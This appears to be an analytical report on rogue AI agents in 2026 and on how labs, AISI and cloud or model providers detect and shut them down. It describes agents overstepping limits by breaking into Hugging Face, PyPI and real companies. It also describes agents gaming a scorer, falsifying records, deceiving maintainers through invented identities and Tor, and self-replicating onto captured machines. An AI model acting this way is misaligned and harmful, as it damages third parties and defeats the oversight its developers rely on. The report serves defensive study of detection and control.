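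OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and a copy of the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

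The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave much the same motive in its first statement. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

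This conclusion rests partly on an analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most new agents arrived. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The two motives overlap considerably, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

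The investigation has other limits that matter for judging how well the agents hid. It covered June 26 to July 13 but concentrated on the final week, and it did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited it to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI didn't pay them but provided the roughly $400,000 of computing they used.

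The investigation's biggest weakness is probably its reliance on AI. Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that took some time to catch, such as missing a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

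### How good was the agents' strategy?

The agents were surprisingly good at working together. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that was running out of budget handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent then became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents specialised in particular parts of the attack, claimed ownership of shared tools, and adopted commands for asking others to wait. To guard against impersonation, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

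Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Coordinators recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets for experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks, in order to learn more about the scorer or the test machines. At least one volunteer tried to trigger a reset of its own machine and was not heard from again. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

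The coordination often broke down, though. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others ignored requests to pause or interfered with each other's work on Hugging Face's servers.

The agents were much worse at secrecy than at teamwork. They used an OpenAI server to discuss the attack, and wrote down their intentions in reasoning that OpenAI recorded. When they did try to hide something, it was mostly from software. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, although the cases that the investigators found were all small tests. The agents wanted to fool the scorer, and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but they very rarely mentioned people who might investigate them.

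There were a few exceptions. One agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and another chose a stolen account because it looked established enough for a dataset's owner to trust. Hugging Face also mentioned "decoy activity" in its first disclosure, without saying whether the agents meant it to mislead anyone. OpenAI's review likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. However, both reviews relied heavily on AI to search the transcripts, and such a search would be most likely to miss good concealment.

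The agents also misjudged their situation. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they attacked another company for several days without raising their scores. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, one of the remaining agents attributed the error message to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait for the service to recover. An agent with better strategic skill would at least have considered that it had been caught.

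These agents fit the description of strong technical skill and weak strategic skill fairly well, except for their teamwork. But they were trying to pass a test and may have seen no reason to hide from people, so their openness is weak evidence about how well the same model could keep a secret if its goal depended on it.

Developers also can't count on agents to report each other. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Yet a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. One agent that found a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but it posted this on the message board instead of alerting a human.

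### Did anyone catch the agents early?

The answer depends on which event counts as the start and whose response counts as the end. The table below uses two end points: the last recovered action on July 13, slightly after Hugging Face noticed the attack, and OpenAI's alert on July 19.

| Clock starts at | Until Hugging Face cut off access | Until OpenAI's alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First unauthorised internet access through Artifactory (May 26) | 48 days | 54 days |
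| Return to the internet after the rebuild (July 8) | 5.6 days | 11.5 days |
| First recovered action (July 9) | 4.5 days | 10.4 days |
| First secrets from Hugging Face (July 11, 04:38) | 2.4 days | 8.3 days |
| First command on Hugging Face's servers (July 11, 16:07) | 1.9 days | 7.8 days |

Hugging Face detected the attack quite quickly by ordinary standards. It had little chance of seeing it before July 10, when an agent first tried the exposed credentials. Its delay was therefore at most a little over three days, compared with a median of ten days for detecting intruders. But the agents went from their first command to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Someone would have had to respond on Saturday night to catch them before they had that access.

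OpenAI's delay is harder to assess because it could be counted from either May 26 or July 8. Counting from May 26 treats several models and training runs as one continuous operation, and OpenAI could fairly object that the July agents were different. Counting from July 8 avoids this problem but gives OpenAI credit for a rebuild that held the agents back for less than two days. The earlier date seems more useful for judging whether a developer would catch agents like these, because the behaviour was the same and staff had already seen it. Even counting from July 8, OpenAI took slightly longer than the ten-day median, although the agents were running on its own computers.

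Whether the agents were caught early enough also depends on what catching them had to prevent. They did no damage on a national scale, and OpenAI's report describes no attempt to copy the model to outside machines, so no copies survived the shutdown. But Hugging Face lost private source code and had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, so it could reasonably say the agents were caught too late.

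If the detection delay ends when someone notices the agents, even if nobody acts, OpenAI's shortest delay came in June. Its responders found the message board about a day after the agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The tests then continued for another three weeks, apart from a short pause in early July.

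## How were other misbehaving agents discovered?

Most of the other misbehaving agents discovered in 2026 were found months late, when their developer reviewed old records. The quicker discoveries began with a general security alarm about unusual network traffic. The table lists the best-documented cases, with the longest delay first. All of these agents were in training or being tested.

| Agents | What they did | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
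| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into outside systems during a hacking test | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model (from April 2026) | Broke into three organisations during hacking tests | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
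| Claude Haiku 4.5 (July 18, 2026) | Sent police a false tip about a murder | Anthropic, in its own test logs | 72 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 25–28, 2026) | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | The UK AI Security Institute, after a network alert | About 3 days |
| ROME, in training at Alibaba | Mined cryptocurrency | Alibaba's staff, after firewall alerts | Unknown |

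### Alarms meant for ordinary intruders

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained a coding agent called ROME by having it attempt tasks in sandboxes. *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper about ROME, describes ROCK, the system that ran these sandboxes and was supposed to keep them secure. During training, ROME nevertheless used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being asked. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team at first took it for an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in. They found the real cause by comparing the times of the alerts with records of the agent's actions.

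Cryptocurrency mining was a poor choice for an agent that wanted to stay hidden, because mining software usually has to keep contacting outside servers, and security tools can recognise that traffic. The firewall could detect the mining without identifying an AI agent as the source. Staff took longer to trace the mining to the agent than to detect it, because they first looked for a human culprit.

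The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also discovered misbehaving agents through a general alarm. In late July it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

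In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. This agent was considerably more strategic than most of the Hugging Face attackers, who rarely thought about human investigators.

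The same agent was discovered because it used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. An anonymity tool can hide an agent from the websites it visits, but its use is easy to spot for whoever runs the network the agent is on. AISI's security team saw data leaving through Tor on the morning of July 28. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

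AISI responded quickly once the alarm went off, but it was somewhat lucky. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and by then the agents had been acting against real people for about three days. If the agents had not used Tor, they might have gone unnoticed until someone read the transcripts. AISI has since improved its monitoring and sandboxes (AISI, 2026).

People outside AISI had also become suspicious. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who thought it looked malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. They prevented most of the possible harm, though AISI admits that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided. They could reject what the agent sent them but had no way to shut it down.

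### Break-ins that Anthropic found months later

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents involving its own models. Two days later, its staff began searching 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents they had found by July 24. The company Irregular had supplied the test environments. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it on.

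Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it found the real company online, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but continued anyway.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first spent a long time trying to get an email address, which it thought required a phone number, which in turn required money. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

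The third model, a research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the test.

Anthropic said in a September 9 follow-up that none of these agents tried to conceal evidence, and that each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The transcripts were on the company's own systems, but the earliest of the three incidents still went unnoticed for about three months, and by then the agents had long since finished. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that careless agents are soon caught.

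Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three victim organisations by July 30, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package quickly, after about an hour, but Mythos 5 kept the credentials it had already collected, and nobody traced the upload to Anthropic.

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, because the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that had internet access. Staff found this set in August while assembling material for METR, and it contained a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

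Those four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts that Claude read. No human team could read them all, so a review of this size depends on how well the AI reader understands them.

Finding an incident is also easier than judging it. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements that they thought the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly went on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and says it relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

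### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases that Anthropic rates as much less severe than the break-ins and says had minimal impact. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

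One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia Police Department. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, quoting Anthropic's report, that Haiku 4.5's instructions banned it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. Whether the model broke its rules therefore depends on whether a false lead in a murder case counts as destructive. It seems fair to say it does, though a programmer writing those instructions may have been thinking of deleted files.

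Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28 and told the police nine days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had the tip in their own records all that time, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. This kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but also from asking where it had come from.

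The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, had already described a classifier that detects when agents try to escape a test or unexpectedly get onto the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. That could have cut the delay for the break-ins from months to minutes. It would have been less useful for the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be online.

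### What METR meant by an active investigation

In all these cases, nearly all the delay came before anyone started looking. Anthropic took about a day to find three incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and AISI took minutes to find the malicious code after an alert. This affects how to interpret the most careful outside assessment of rogue agents inside AI companies.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR saw the unedited reasoning of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies monitored those models. It also analysed 44 incidents. METR asked whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the companies' safeguards. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large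 one from an active investigation or made it survive a determined effort to shut it down.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because people conducting an active investigation already suspect something. They can compare running programs with the jobs staff have approved, combine records from several teams, and suspend whatever they can't explain. A rogue deployment that couldn't withstand such scrutiny may still last a long time if nobody investigates it.

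The chance of catching a deployment in time is the chance that an investigation begins in time, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. With illustrative values of 30% and 95%, the result is about 29%. Perfect investigators would raise it only to 30%, while doubling the chance of starting an investigation in time would raise it to 57%. METR's finding is about the second factor, and the cases in the table suggest that the first is much lower. An investigation also has to continue until it reaches the cause. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board in June but let the test continue.

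METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after March, because the agents' capabilities were improving quickly. The July attack on Hugging Face partly fits this forecast. The agents got back onto the internet within two days of a server rebuild, but they did not survive when OpenAI eventually shut down their test. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

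METR also acknowledges weaknesses in the process. Any company could have dropped out without the public knowing, and all four could remove non-public information about themselves. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, partly because it relies on good relations with the companies. However, it could publish the report without the companies' approval, which its earlier arrangements had not always allowed.

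The 44 incidents also don't include one from January, before the assessment began, when the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic didn't find out until August, so METR could not have known about it.

### Why known cases can't show what share is caught

The January break-in is an example of a general selection problem. People know about a rogue agent only if someone has found it, so every known case is a success for detection, however late. If companies had found ten rogue agents, those cases would look the same whether they were the only ten or 1% of a thousand.

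The delays in the table have a related bias. As of early December 2026, an agent that first misbehaved on November 1 could be on the list only if someone had found it within about five weeks. A similar agent that stays hidden until next summer will have a much longer delay, but it isn't on the list yet. Discovery therefore tends to look faster for recent cases than it really is. This may partly explain why the oldest dated case in the table has the longest delay and the newest has the shortest.

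A case also has to become public to appear in the table. Anthropic's models appear in four of the five rows, but that doesn't show they misbehave more than other companies' models. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, and a company that never looked would have nothing to report. Anthropic has urged other labs to do similar reviews.

Public collections of incidents have these problems and others. The AI Incident Database, which catalogues reported harms from AI systems, lists the Opus 4.7 break-in under July 30, the day Anthropic disclosed it, so a detection delay calculated from that date would be zero. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for misbehaviour in conversations that users have posted online. It can find cases that no company has announced, but only if a user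 noticed something odd and shared it. These collections are useful for learning what kinds of things agents do, but a rising count could mean more misbehaviour, more users or just more interest in the subject.

### How to estimate the missing cases

A company can estimate how much its everyday monitoring misses by reviewing old logs, as Anthropic did. Anthropic knew of none of the four break-ins before the reviews began, so its ordinary monitoring had missed them all. Reviews can miss incidents too. The first one failed because it didn't cover the right transcripts, and a better reader would not have fixed that. The false tip surfaced almost three weeks after Anthropic had published the results of its 481-million-transcript search. Those results ruled out only incidents as severe as the break-ins, so the false tip doesn't contradict them, but it shows that a very large search can leave smaller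 incidents undiscovered.

Companies could also plant fake incidents in their logs and count how many their monitors or reviewers find. If they planted 300 and found every one, they could be fairly confident of missing less than 1% of similar incidents. But people would naturally model the fakes on incidents they already know about, so this estimate might not apply to the incidents they have missed, which may look different.

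Anthropic did something similar on a small scale by testing its newer monitors on the real break-ins. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it made the same mistake as Mythos 5 about whether the internet was real. These results are useful, but three incidents are a very small sample. A monitor that misses half of all such incidents would still catch all three one time in eight.

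A third method estimates the total number of rogue agents by comparing two independent detectors. Suppose network alerts reveal 20 rogue agents and transcript reviews reveal 15, with 10 on both lists. The alerts found 10 of the 15 agents in the reviews, or two-thirds, so the 20 agents in the alerts are probably about two-thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 30. The two lists together contain 25 agents, so about five are missing. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. Ecologists use this method to count animals that they catch, mark and release.

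The estimate is much too low if both detectors find the same easy cases. For example, if each detector finds 80% of 25 careless agents and 4% of 100 careful ones, each will find about 24 agents, with around 16 on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 36, when the true number is 125. The company would think it had missed four agents when it had missed 93, nearly all of them the careful ones that people should worry about most.

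The formula implies that Anthropic's two searches together found every break-in. The first found three and the second found four, including those three, so the estimated total is four. But the searches were far from independent, because AI agents played a large part in both and Anthropic already knew about all four break-ins before it began the second.

Repeating an incident in a simulation is another way to check whether others were missed. In Anthropic's imitation of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did similar things about 30% of the time. If a company had run 100 similar tests with a newer model and found only five incidents, it would have reason to suspect that it had missed some. It would have to be careful, because rates vary enormously with the conditions. Mythos 5 misbehaved in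 21% of its AISI runs, while Anthropic's July review found incidents in only six of 141,006 runs, probably because few of those runs had a working internet connection. Chance also affects the results. The research model that stopped its attack in the real incident kept attacking in most of the repeats.

We can estimate fairly well how often victims notice if we count only the cases that someone else found, because the victim's alertness had no effect on whether those cases became known. This excludes the attack on Hugging Face, which the company detected itself, and leaves the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July and the Philadelphia police. None of the three had noticed. Even if half of all victims noticed, there would be a one in eight chance that none of these three would have, so the true rate could be much higher than zero. More cases would narrow the range quickly, and developers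 could collect this information by asking each organisation they notify whether it had already noticed.

All of these methods except the last need a record of what the agent did. Every agent in the table ran on machines where its developer or tester kept such records. Nobody has documented a comparable case on hardware that no company monitors, which could mean that there have been none or that nobody could see them. Defenders would depend mostly on victims to report such agents, so victims' poor track record is more worrying for them than for agents inside a laboratory.

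## Could cloud and model providers find and shut down a rogue agent?

Once its staff decide to act, a cloud or model company can usually cut off a rogue agent's access very quickly. Deciding takes longer, because the agent's account can look much like any other customer's. If an agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it doesn't depend on a model company, and only someone who controls the machine can stop it.

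### What each provider can see and switch off

| Provider | What it can see | What it can switch off | What it can't reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | Prompts, the model's replies, account details | Requests, access keys, accounts | Programs on the customer's machine, and models that people have downloaded |
| Cloud company | Bills, network traffic, processor use | Machines, connections, accounts | The content of encrypted traffic, and machines at other companies |
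| Hosting or code platform, such as Hugging Face or GitHub | Logins, uploads, downloads | Credentials, files, accounts | Copies that someone has already downloaded |

The model company can best see what an agent is trying to do, because it receives the agent's plans as text. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered an agent's output the most reliable sign that something was wrong. They recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use the skills of a government hacking team for a trivial purpose. An agent with strong technical skill and poor judgement would probably do both.

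A cloud company knows less than a model company about an agent's purpose, but it can shut down the whole machine, including programs that never contact a model company. Heavy processor use and large data transfers are weak evidence of a rogue agent, since they are also normal for an AI start-up. Reading the customer's files might show whether the agent is rogue, but cloud companies generally promise not to do that without good reason.

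A hosting platform can do less, but it can act on weaker evidence, because if it revokes a credential by mistake, the real owner only has to request a new one. But if an agent has stolen a dozen credentials, revoking one still leaves it with eleven others.

### How Anthropic cut off an espionage campaign

In the best-documented case of a provider cutting off an AI-run attack, people directed the AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, but people chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack, and decided which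 data to take.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out how far it went. It banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Those ten days cover only the investigation after Anthropic detected the attack. Anthropic doesn't say when the attackers began, only that they avoided notice for long enough to launch their campaign. They had told Claude that they worked for security companies doing defensive tests, and their software split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity, which peaked at several operations per second.

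A strategically weak agent might be easier to spot, since it may not think of a cover story or hide its overall plan from the model company. But this campaign involved many targets at once, while a single agent doing one foolish thing might send no more requests than a busy programmer.

The bans may not have ended the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had passed their access on to other teams, and it could see only what they did with Claude. A ban would do more harm to a rogue agent that relied on Claude than to these attackers, because losing its accounts would stop the agent itself unless it could switch to another model.

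### From the first alert to the last copy

Suppose a university notices an intruder coming from a rented machine, and the intruder is a rogue agent with copies elsewhere. Ending every copy would take roughly five steps:

1. The university reports the machine's address to the cloud company. The report joins a queue of complaints about spam and ordinary hacking, and it may not mention AI.
2. The cloud company works out who is using the machine. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company has to ask the reseller, who may be slow to answer.
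3. Its staff decide whether to suspend the machine. The account may belong to a real business whose password the agent stole, and suspending it could take that business offline.
4. Investigators find out which model the agent uses. If it sends requests to a model company, that company can revoke the access key and look for similar requests from other accounts. Someone has to save the machine's records first, because deleting the machine could also delete the evidence of which key it used.
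5. The companies involved look for other copies, some of them at providers that have received no complaint.

Brokers can also make it harder to find the right company to contact. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Hydra Host*, reviewed a broker that offers GPUs from many data centres. They found that the broker left out much of the information customers would need to tell which provider owned a machine. The broker presumably knows, but asking it adds another delay.

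Delays matter because a single copy could make 10 to 20 more during a ten-hour wait at the speed Air and colleagues measured, if it could find enough suitable machines.

The last step, stopping every copy of the agent, is the hardest. Suppose there are 20 copies and providers have an independent 95% chance of finding and stopping each one. The chance that they stop all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If one copy survives and the population doubles every two days, there will be 20 copies again in about nine days. Providers would need to keep looking for at least that long after the incident seemed to be over.

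Providers also have to choose between suspending each copy as they find it and waiting until they can suspend them all together. Waiting avoids warning the agent but gives it more time to do harm. Suspending each copy immediately seems better against a strategically weak agent, because it may not understand the warning. One of the agents at Hugging Face assumed it had lost access because of maintenance and decided to wait. A more skilled agent would probably move its remaining copies.

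All this assumes that the provider controls its own systems. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, expects the next successful rogue agents to try to take over a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that specialises in GPUs, because neoclouds have limited cybersecurity. An agent that succeeded might be able to interfere with the tools staff use to suspend machines.

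This is only a prediction, and the owners would have good reason to notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a run on GPUs in 2026 and a 40% rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPU. A company that lost its H100s to an agent would lose machines it could easily rent out. Its staff could also cut the power and reinstall everything, which would be expensive but hard for software to prevent.

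### Are the companies that serve frontier models the best place to look?

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, from fields including AI security, digital investigations and nuclear non-proliferation, and identified 12 traces that a rogue AI system might leave. The table gives their ratings for six traces that providers could help to find.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
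| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing far more than the task requires, or using skills out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Traffic to companies that serve AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity in public code collections, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set themselves up, such as a default cloud company | Medium | Medium |
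| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

They say the most reliable place to look for rogue agents at present is the traffic to companies that serve frontier models. They argue that AI systems increasingly gain ability from computation done while working on a problem, in addition to their original training. Few companies have enough hardware to provide this computation at the frontier, so an agent that needs a frontier model has to send its reasoning to one of them.

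This seems right for agents that do need a frontier model, but someone still has to recognise the evidence, even if we know where it will be. The attack on Hugging Face, about two weeks after the paper, was almost an ideal case for this method. OpenAI both served the models and owned the computers that the agents ran on, so all their reasoning passed through one company, but OpenAI wasn't reading most of it.

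Rogue agents are hard to recognise because there are so many ordinary customers. Suppose a model company has ten million accounts and rogue agents use 20 of them. A monitor that flags 95% of the rogue accounts and only 0.1% of the others would flag 19 rogue accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 500 flagged accounts would be rogue. Checking every flagged account, at ten minutes each, would take staff about 1,700 hours.

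A second, independent signal would help a lot. If a cloud company checked the same accounts with an equally accurate monitor, about 18 rogue accounts and 10 innocent ones would fail both checks. Real signals wouldn't be fully independent, since an unusual but innocent customer might look odd to both companies. Still, the potential improvement is a strong argument for the data-sharing agreements that Bollinger and colleagues recommend.

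Their paper is less convincing about who could do the monitoring. It claims that outsiders could watch this traffic without privileged access or regulatory powers, but it also acknowledges that the traffic is visible to cloud and model companies. An outside researcher might find some suspicious machines through public internet records, but a cloud company can learn much more from its own network.

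### Copies that need no model company

The experiments by Air and colleagues show how little hardware an agent might need to run on an open-weight model.

Each agent had to break into an easy, undefended machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The success rates below leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Open-weight model | Hardware | Rental price per hour | Success rate |
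| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 GPU | $1–2 | 33% (16 of 48) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 GPUs | $5–8 | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 GPU | $1–2 | 13% (4 of 31) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 GPU | $1–2 | 0% (0 of 25) |

GPT-5.4, a commercial model released in March 2026, only matched the best of these models, at 33%, but Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. The samples are too small to rank the three successful Qwen models with much confidence.

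Refusals gave uneven protection. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never refused. People can also remove safety training from open-weight models.

Copying became less reliable with each machine in a chain. The 19% success rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell to 9% when a copy attacked the next machine and to 6% at the one after that. With only one attempt at each machine, the agent would complete all three steps about 0.1% of the time, though it would do better if it could retry.

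A new copy ran entirely on the machine it had taken over. It sent no requests to a model company, so monitoring requests to model companies would have revealed nothing about it.

The tests with commercial models also suggest that a model provider may be able to stop a rogue agent only during the break-in. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. OpenAI or Anthropic could have seen the requests during the break-in and banned the account, but a ban after the installation would have left the Qwen copy running.

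Others could still notice these copies. Most machines with an A100 or two H100s are in data centres, where the owner could notice a transfer of about 119 gigabytes, the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In some runs the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, which could have a record of the download but little reason to find it odd. The two Qwen3.6 models are also small enough to run on high-end consumer GPUs in a home computer, where no cloud company could notice them.

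Bollinger and colleagues' claim about frontier companies therefore holds only for agents that need a frontier model. An agent would need some strategic skill to stop depending on one, because it would have to accept a less capable model in return for independence, and do so before it lost its account. A weak planner might think of this too late, though one that copies itself at every opportunity could become independent without planning to.

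### Could sellers of computing keep rogue agents out?

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated on an online forum whether rogue agents could keep obtaining computing power. A researcher then at OpenAI thought the threat was overrated. The researcher expected rogue agents to live at the fringes of society while people constantly tried to shut them down. Stopping them from spending money on computing would be relatively easy, even if it might be hard to stop them from earning it through crime. The more copies they ran, the easier they would be to detect. And if governments could coordinate well enough to pause AI development, they could also restrict rogue agents.

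A METR researcher replied that fully shutting out agents of roughly human ability would be difficult. Many GPUs already had untracked owners, and sellers and rental companies often asked for very little identification. Agents could recruit people to buy hardware for them or set up front companies. Even if the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might not. Agents could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest.

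A researcher at Redwood Research agreed that it would be hard to close off legitimate rentals, because governments would have to control access to ordinary servers with eight H100s each. The researcher guessed that a future frontier model might need 8 to 12 such servers. Another participant said they had rented three the week before without any KYC check.

The METR researcher partly agreed with the OpenAI researcher, accepting that governments could limit the size of the agents' operations and probably keep them off most of the world's GPUs. But the OpenAI researcher was mainly asking whether rogue agents could compete with AI companies, while the METR researcher was asking whether anyone could eliminate them. Both could be right, in which case small groups of agents might survive for years without becoming serious rivals.

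For strategically weak agents, the OpenAI researcher makes the stronger argument about the more elaborate schemes. Recruiting reliable helpers, running a front company and keeping hundreds of groups separate require secrecy and judgement that such agents lack. But renting a server from a company that doesn't vet its customers requires very little of either.

Smaller models have also made that easy route more useful since 2024. The three servers in the anecdote had 24 H100s, which might be too few to run one copy of the frontier model that the Redwood researcher imagined but would be enough for 12 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A rule that covered only very large rentals would miss a rental of that size.

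### Identity checks in the United States, the European Union and China

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud computing. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, ensure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

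The department closed its public consultation in April 2024 but had not issued a final rule by late 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The order behind the identity checks, which Trump signed in January 2021, stayed in force, so the department could still finish that part of the rule. Without a final rule, American companies mostly decide for themselves how much to ask new customers.

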